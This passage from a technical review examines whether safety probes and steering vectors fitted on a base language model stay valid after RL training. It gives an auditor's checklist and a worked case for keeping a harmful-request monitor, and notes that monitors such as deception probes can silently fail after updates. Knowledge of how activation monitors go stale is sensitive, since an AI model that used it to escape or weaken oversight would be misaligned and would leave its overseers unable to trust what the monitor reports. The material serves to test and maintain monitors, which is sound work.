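Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between the three models, whose activation spaces have different coordinates. They ran neutral texts through models A and B and fitted one linear map, *M*, from A's activations to B's and another, *N*, from B's to A's. A steering vector *δ* is a displacement, so it becomes *Mδ* in model B. A probe *w* from model A has to score an activation *h* from model B after *N* maps it back to A's space. Since *w*·(*Nh*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*h*, the probe becomes *N*ᵀ*w* in model B, where *N*ᵀ is the transpose of *N*.

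After RL, steering vectors and probes could need different corrections. Suppose training doubled one activation coordinate and the later layers halved their weights on it, so that the model behaved as before. The old steering vector would need twice its old value in that coordinate to have the same effect, while the old probe would need half its old weight. An auditor who reused both unchanged would steer too weakly along that coordinate and give it too much weight in the probe. If training had only rotated the activation space, both would need the same rotation.

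In the experiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. Transferred class differences, used as steering vectors, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. The AUCs are close to 1, which makes the probes look better preserved than they are. Measured by class separation (*d′*), the probes kept 65% to 79%, a larger share than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors.

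No pair consists of a base model and its RL-trained successor. The three models come from different developers, and all had already been post-trained. An RL successor starts with its parent's coordinates, so a steering vector from the parent should lose less of its effect than one from an unrelated model, but the study can't show how much less.

### Refusal after three kinds of training

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, separately using ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Only ORPO counts as RL in the sparsity literature, and only in the broad sense of Mukherjee and colleagues, whose list includes an ORPO model. Nguyen and colleagues left out methods in which a model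 learns from its own answers, so their results don't cover GRPO.

In all three models, every method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based SFT, so grouping the methods into "RL" and "SFT" would have wrongly suggested that ORPO was the outlier.

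The researchers also looked for the components that cause refusal by swapping activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the dominant effect after SFT, and it worked against refusal. After reasoning-based SFT, the MLP in layer 31 had the dominant effect, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many MLPs. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs after all three methods. In Gemma, the ranking of components after SFT and ORPO was unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts, so those details are less reliable.

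Steering worked very differently across the models. The next table shows the Llama models' accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions as the researchers increased the steering strength.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.5% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Reasoning-based SFT | 31.5% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Steering barely changed the Gemma models' accuracy on the same questions. In Gemma trained with reasoning-based SFT, steering towards refusal cut the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points when applied in the layers where the refusal direction was largest, and by 5.8 points when applied in the layers with the most causal effect on refusal. The ORPO version of Gemma refused 31.2% of safe prompts, and steering it away from refusal lowered that rate to 20.4%.

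These contrasts may not be due to training method alone, because the data also differed. The SFT runs used 20,000 prompts, four-fifths of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. Unlike Sadeghi and Becker, the researchers didn't hold the side effect constant, so the collapse in Llama may partly reflect steering that was strong relative to its activations. They also computed refusal directions separately for each trained model, so the experiment tests how training changes a model's response to steering, but not whether the base model's vector still works.

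### RL that trains only added vectors

If RL mostly works by pushing activations in directions that the later layers already respond to, those layers need to change less. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) tested this by freezing every weight and using RL to train only one added vector per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant training 131,072 new numbers while 8 billion weights stayed frozen. Across 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the results ranged from 7 points worse than full RL to 8 points better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2% on grade-school maths with either method.

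This is the extreme case for the sparsity argument, because none of the original weights change. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 73.8% on the same test. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since only a correct answer inside a box earned the reward. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, by the same group, supports this explanation. Adding the word "To" to the end of each prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from training a vector in the last layer.

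Probes fitted before such training might not work after it either. The first added vector shifts both classes equally, which can make a probe's threshold wrong. Later layers then process shifted inputs, so the difference between the classes can change as well.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained similar vectors to make a frozen model imitate its RL-trained version. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from RL. They did much worse at imitating a model that had not gone through RL. Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the output, where the steering strength had to vary from token to token.

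*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports a similar contrast. The researchers steered a base model with 5 to 15 vectors and used a reasoning model to decide when to apply each one. This recovered about 76% of the gap between the two models when the reasoning model was trained with RL, and 11% when it was trained with SFT on another model's answers. For QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT and then RL, the figure was about 20%, so a final RL stage doesn't make a model behave like one trained with RL alone.

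Outside language models, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a robot policy recovered 50% to 90% of RL's improvement when it was steered along the shifts that RL had caused. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), using RL to train only the vectors added to a frozen image generator improved it more than full RL did.

In all of these experiments, the base model's own layers process the added vector. The results are good evidence that those layers already respond to directions RL can use. They are weaker evidence about how ordinary RL changes the layers, because it changes weights at every depth. Also, vectors that recover 85% of a gain in test scores do not necessarily reproduce 85% of the internal change.

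Cai and colleagues also trained eight vectors per layer one after another, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. On a set of science questions, the first gave 67.5% accuracy on its own and the eighth gave 62.0%. Very different directions can therefore produce similar behaviour, so a low cosine between an old steering vector and a new one doesn't prove that the old one has stopped working. Getting similar behaviour from such different directions may require vectors at many layers, since *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that perpendicular alternatives did clearly worse when only one layer had a vector.

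### Old vectors in new models

None of these experiments adds a base model's vector to a model trained from that base model with RL alone. The closest tests use models produced by instruction tuning, further pretraining or SFT.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* used RL to train vectors on one model and inserted them into related models. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks. The last column is the gain from the base model's vectors as a share of the gain from the recipient's own vectors.

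| Recipient | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, base model's prompt template | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, different template | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | None |

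The two Llama rows use the same vectors and weights. Changing the text around each question removed the whole benefit, so an auditor should test an old vector in the template that the successor will use. The 55% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is based on a gain of less than two points.

The same paper gives an example of later layers weakening a vector's effect. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 brought the average score to about 21%, while vectors at neighbouring layers reached 36% to 38%. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. If one component can do this in an unchanged model, RL that changes such a component could weaken a vector that used to work.

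Fine-tuning can also give a direction a steering effect it lacked before. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They ran reasoning text through Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled successor and computed a vector in each from the words shortly before backtracking began. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model's vector induced backtracking in the successor about as well as the successor's own vector, but neither vector induced it in the base model.

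Ward and colleagues examined only one pair of models, and the successor was trained with SFT. They measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait". Adding random noise also made these words more frequent, though less so than adding the vector. The base model's vector was a poor probe because it was active throughout the text and didn't cleanly track backtracking. A direction can therefore steer a successor without detecting the behaviour it causes, and a vector that had no effect in the base model can steer the model after training.

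## What evidence would justify reusing base-model tools after RL?

An auditor deciding whether to keep a particular probe for a particular successor model needs test results on that successor, not a general theory of RL. The seven checks below are roughly in order of increasing effort. The early ones need only the weight files or unlabelled prompts, and any of them can end the process. The auditor should write down the pass mark for each check before seeing a result, as Sadeghi and Becker did for their transfer tests.

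### Confirm the parent and the size of the change

Subtracting the successor's weights from those of each candidate parent takes minutes and tests whether the stated parent is the true one. The true parent should be much the closest by Euclidean distance, so the stated parent fails the test if another public model is closer. This guards against blaming RL for changes that an earlier SFT stage made. It is still unclear whether such changes explain Nabi's 63-degree turn.

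The same subtraction shows the first layer that changed. If the probe reads the residual stream before that layer, its scores are the same in both models for the same tokens, so the auditor needs no further tests of the probe.

The auditor should also check whether training changed the model's behaviour. Tsatsos dropped four RL models because they had barely changed. A barely changed model is good news for someone who has to monitor only that successor, but it isn't evidence that the probe would still work after a longer or stronger run.

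A higher benchmark score alone does not show that the model changed in the way the auditor cares about. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths with GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when they counted only answers in the required format, but from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error, when they ignored the format. The model had mostly learned to format its answers correctly, so a probe that still works after this run could fail after a run that changes how the model reasons.

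### Measure drift at the probe's layer

Next, the auditor runs a few hundred prompts through both models and records the activations at the probe's layer. Both models must receive identical tokens, including any template around the prompt. The prompts don't need labels, but they should resemble the monitor's real traffic and include some suspicious ones, because RL might change the activations on those and not on ordinary prompts.

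The change in each prompt's probe score is more useful than the drift of the whole activation, because most of that drift doesn't affect the score. If every score moves by only a few per cent of the gap between the two classes' average scores, the old probe will rank and flag prompts almost exactly as before. If all the scores move by about the same amount, the threshold is wrong but the ranking is intact. This check fails if the changes differ between prompts by about as much as scores already vary within a class, because the ranking may have changed and measuring how much requires labelled prompts.

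Drift measured at one layer does not reliably predict drift at another. Du and colleagues tracked SAE features through the run and found that the largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24, and 0.060 at layer 27, the last of the 28 layers.

### Apply the old probe unchanged

With labelled prompts, the auditor can measure the old probe's AUC on the base model and on the RL-trained model, along with the AUC of a new probe fitted on the RL-trained model. The old probe fails the check if its AUC drops by more than the auditor decided in advance to accept. If the new probe does as well as the old probe did on the base model, refitting solves the problem. If the new probe also does worse, the RL-trained model separates the classes less well at that layer, and the auditor should try other layers.

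Small test sets can't detect small drops in AUC. On a test set the size of XSTest, with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, an AUC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Scoring both probes on the same prompts narrows the margin of error for the difference between their AUCs.

Old probes may fail more often than Tsatsos's results suggest. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested several safety monitors on several open models. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, mostly left the old monitors working, but fine-tuning often made them stale. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Das and Fioretto applied probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version and found lower accuracy at most layers.

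Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since a shift in scores can lower accuracy without lowering AUC. Neither result isolates the effect of RL, because Duan's fine-tuned models used LoRA and its variants, and chat models normally go through SFT.

### Reset the threshold

A probe fitted by logistic regression has a default threshold of zero, the score at which it gives equal probability to a prompt being safe or unsafe. Tsatsos tested this threshold on OR-Bench and on 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. The table gives the results for the four base models, before any change of model.

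| Base model | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged | Toxic prompts flagged at a threshold set on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 34% |

The probes would rarely have blocked ordinary requests, but they would have blocked about a third of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the distilled successors, they would have blocked up to 68% of those harmless requests.

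For the last column, Tsatsos chose the threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, because they received lower scores. Only the prompts changed between the two tests, so a threshold can fail without any retraining of the model. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probes were trained on the XSTest prompts. A probe tends to give its training prompts more extreme scores than new ones, which would push the threshold too high.

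An auditor should set the probe's threshold on the RL-trained model, using prompts that resemble real traffic and that the probe has never seen. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless prompts. If the target is 1%, only ten of a thousand harmless prompts score above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The probe fails the check if no threshold keeps false alarms tolerable while catching enough harmful prompts.

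Stale monitors can often be repaired without labels. Duan repaired every one, in the cases where repair was relevant, by realigning the successor's activations with the base model's. The right threshold also does not always shift much. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that the old threshold's false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two for the pair of models that Das and Fioretto studied. It also reports that safety-oriented fine-tuning moved flag rates more than the same amount of general fine-tuning. If RL behaves similarly, checking the threshold matters more after a run that rewards refusals than after a run on maths.

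### Compare with a classifier that reads only the text

A probe could keep working after RL because it mostly detects the words of the prompt, which RL can't change. A classifier that takes only the text as input gives the same answer for every successor model, so it never needs transferring. If the probe does no better than this classifier, the auditor has no reason to use the probe.

Tsatsos tried four such classifiers on XSTest. The one based on short sequences of characters did best, while prompt length alone did no better than chance. The probes beat the best classifier in all eight rounds for all four models. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead was 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B. The Llama-3.1-8B probe fails the check there because its lead was only 0.03 and the error margins overlap.

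The harmless prompts have to look like harmful ones. When Tsatsos compared toxic prompts with ordinary instructions instead of benign but alarming requests, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. Similarly, prompt length alone separated maths problems from trivia in Nabi's first dataset, with an AUC of 0.994, and the two sets still differed in vocabulary after their lengths were matched.

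### Compare the turn with control directions

The auditor can also check whether training acted on the concept in particular by comparing how far its direction turned with how far control directions like Tsatsos's turned. The check fails if the concept turned clearly further than nearly all the controls. With 38 unrelated controls, that would happen by chance about one time in 39. Most of Tsatsos's controls reuse the same eight prompt groups, so they overlap and the true odds are less clear.

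This check adds little for a probe that has already passed on labelled prompts, because the angle predicted the loss of accuracy poorly in Tsatsos's models. It is more useful for concepts that the auditor can't label. If the harmfulness direction turned about as much as the controls, an untested direction has probably turned by a similar amount. If it turned noticeably more, RL may have had a larger effect on other safety concepts too.

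### Steer at several strengths

An auditor who also steers with the direction needs a further test, because the successor's later layers may respond differently to the same steering. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at equal side effects suits this purpose. They tried six steering strengths, from 2% to 80% of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen. An auditor could run the same comparison with the base model's vector in both models, and with the successor's own vector and a random vector in the successor.

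Testing steering at a single strength can give the wrong answer. When Du and colleagues added the features that RL had strengthened to the base model, accuracy in the required format rose from 5.0% without steering to 7.5% at strength 5 and 19.2% at strength 10, then fell to 11.7% at strength 15 and zero at strength 20. Their earlier analysis used very large strengths, ignored the answer format, and wrongly concluded that steering was useless or harmful.

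The random vector is needed for comparison because steering in any direction changes behaviour somewhat. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", the models declined to answer more of the questions they had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently. The increase was 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction with the same side effect. The base-model vector fails the test if it has little more effect than a random one in the RL-trained model, or much less effect there than in the base model.

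*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this test on real RL successors. It computed steering vectors on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and added them unchanged to two models trained from it with RL, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. It compared each steered model with the same model unsteered. An auditor repeating this should also compute fresh vectors on each successor, to measure how much of their effect the old vectors keep.

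### Which weight measurements help?

One measurement worth making on the weight files is which layer is the first to change. A probe that reads activations from before that layer will still work, but this will rarely help because sparse updates reach almost every part of a model. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a 30-billion-weight model before and after single RL steps and found that only 5% to 6% of its weight matrices and vectors had no changed entries.

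The spectral norm of the change in each weight matrix is also useful evidence. If the norms are tiny for every layer before the probe, the activations there can't have moved far unless later layers strongly amplified the shifts from earlier ones. However, a large norm doesn't show that the activations moved far.

The most specific measurement is a prediction of how much the probe's own score will change. Let *s* be the score for one prompt and *D* the change in the weights. For small changes,

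Δ*s* ≈ Σ (∂*s*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ) · *D*ᵢⱼ

where the sum covers every weight before the probe's layer. One backward pass per prompt gives the derivatives. An auditor who has the successor can get the exact change by running it, so the formula is mainly useful for finding out which layers caused a change. Developers can also use it during training to see that a run is starting to move a probe.

The sparsity percentage adds little to these three because it reflects only how many entries of *D* are non-zero, not their sizes, signs or derivatives. As an invented example, suppose RL changes 40 million of the 200 million weights before a probe, so the update is 80% sparse. Each changed weight moves by 0.0001 and has a derivative of 0.001. If the signs are random, the probe's score typically changes by about 0.0006. If every change pushes the score the same way, it changes by 4, which could be as large as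 the gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

Hu and colleagues also found that the percentage of unchanged weights depends heavily on the number format. A GRPO step left 0.5% of weights unchanged in 32 bits, 97.6% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16), 99.4% in bf16 and 99.9% in an 8-bit format.

### A worked decision

Suppose an auditor has a probe for harmful requests, fitted on a base model, and receives a checkpoint made by training that model with RL on maths. The developer reports that 87% of the weights are unchanged. The auditor has 500 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts that were not used to fit the probe, and can tolerate false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones. Before testing, the auditor decides to keep the old probe only if, at that false-alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts it catches is at most 5 percentage points lower than for a new probe fitted on the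 checkpoint.

The weight files confirm the parent model, but the first change is in the first layer, so the probe is not guaranteed to work after RL. Maths accuracy rose from 48% to 61% even when the auditor ignored the answer format, so the model did change. On identical tokens, the probe's scores rose by an average of about 0.6 within-class standard deviations. The table shows the results on the labelled prompts, assuming that the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance.

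| | Base model, old probe | Successor, old probe, old threshold | Successor, old probe, new threshold | Successor, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 75% | 89% | 73% | 76% |

With the old threshold, the old probe catches 89% of harmful prompts, but only because every score went up, and it now raises three times as many false alarms. With the new threshold, it catches 364 of the 500 harmful prompts and the fresh probe catches 380. If the fresh probe catches 18 prompts that the old one misses, and the old one catches 2 that the fresh one misses, the loss is 3.2 points. The 95% interval is roughly 1.5 to 4.9, just inside the limit.

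A text-only classifier has an AUC of 0.70 on the same prompts and would catch 18% of the harmful ones, so the probe detects more than wording. The concept direction rotated by 17 degrees and the control directions by 12 to 20, which gives no evidence that RL affected harmfulness in particular. The auditor keeps the old probe with the new threshold and doesn't test steering, because the probe is used only for monitoring.

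The auditor could just as well switch to the fresh probe, which already exists. The result is more useful for later checkpoints from the same run than for this one. Subtracting the average change in score, which requires no labels, would have cut false alarms to 5.2%, so the auditor can use that correction on new checkpoints until there is time for a full test. The decision does not extend to the auditor's other probes. A deception probe could have failed on the same checkpoint, and without labels the auditor would know only that the probe's scores had changed.

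The auditor's decision did not depend on the 87% figure. If the developer had reported 20%, the table could still have contained the same numbers, and the auditor would then have reached the same conclusion.

### The missing experiment

These checks settle individual cases. Nobody has tested whether sparsity predicts anything about concept directions in general, although several groups have run parts of the experiment. Du and colleagues followed one GRPO run through 13 checkpoints, but had no matched SFT run and did not count changed weights or transfer a probe. Tsatsos transferred probes but compared only finished models.

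The full experiment would start an RL run and an SFT run from the same model, with the same prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. A second SFT run on the model's own correct answers would separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of the training method. The learning rate should stay constant, because Du and colleagues traced an apparent plateau in their run to a falling learning rate, and the rate also affects sparsity. Checkpoints should be frequent early on, because Du and colleagues saved one every 50 steps and found that about 86% of the total strengthening of features had happened before step 50.

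At each checkpoint, the researchers would record the share of weights unchanged in bf16 and in 32-bit precision, the norm of the update in each layer, and the drift at several layers. For each concept, they would record the cosine similarity between its direction and the original, the AUC of the transferred probe and of a probe trained on that checkpoint, and the steering effect at a fixed level of side effects. Some concepts should be closely related to the reward, such as whether a prompt needs several steps of arithmetic, and others only distantly related, such as whether a request is harmful or a review is positive.

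Researchers should measure the concept directions in both the 32-bit master weights and their bf16 copy, because the two come from the same training but at any moment their updates differ greatly in sparsity. They are not quite the same model, however. In one run on Qwen3-1.7B, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* found that the bf16 copy reflected the state of the master weights 50 to 150 steps earlier.

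Researchers could also separate the effect of an update's sparsity from that of its size. Multiplying every weight change in the RL update by four would quadruple its norm without changing its sparsity. Shrinking the SFT update to the norm of the RL update would give a dense update and a sparse one of the same size. Comparing concept directions across these artificial models would show whether sparsity or size affects them.

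| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Directions turn further as the norm grows, and equally far after dense and sparse updates of the same norm | Sparsity is a by-product, and auditors should ask developers for norms |
| At the same norm, directions turn less after the sparse update, and the bf16 copy is more stable than the 32-bit one | Sparsity itself protects directions |
| At the same norm, directions turn less after the sparse update, but both copies are equally stable | Something else about RL protects them, such as where its changes fall |
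| Directions close to the reward turn and distant ones don't | Auditors can reuse tools for some concepts and not others |
| Directions turn but the transferred AUC holds | Probes are reusable with a new threshold, and the cosine is the wrong test |
| The transferred AUC holds but steering weakens | Later layers respond differently, so auditors need new steering vectors |
| Nothing moves in either run | Training was too weak to test the question |

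Justifying the reuse of base-model tools would require evidence from several RL runs and more than one model. Du and colleagues compared RL runs that used different algorithms and found that the changes in features were positively correlated for every pair of runs, but the average correlation was only 0.42. A single run could therefore make a direction look stable or unstable for reasons unrelated to sparsity.
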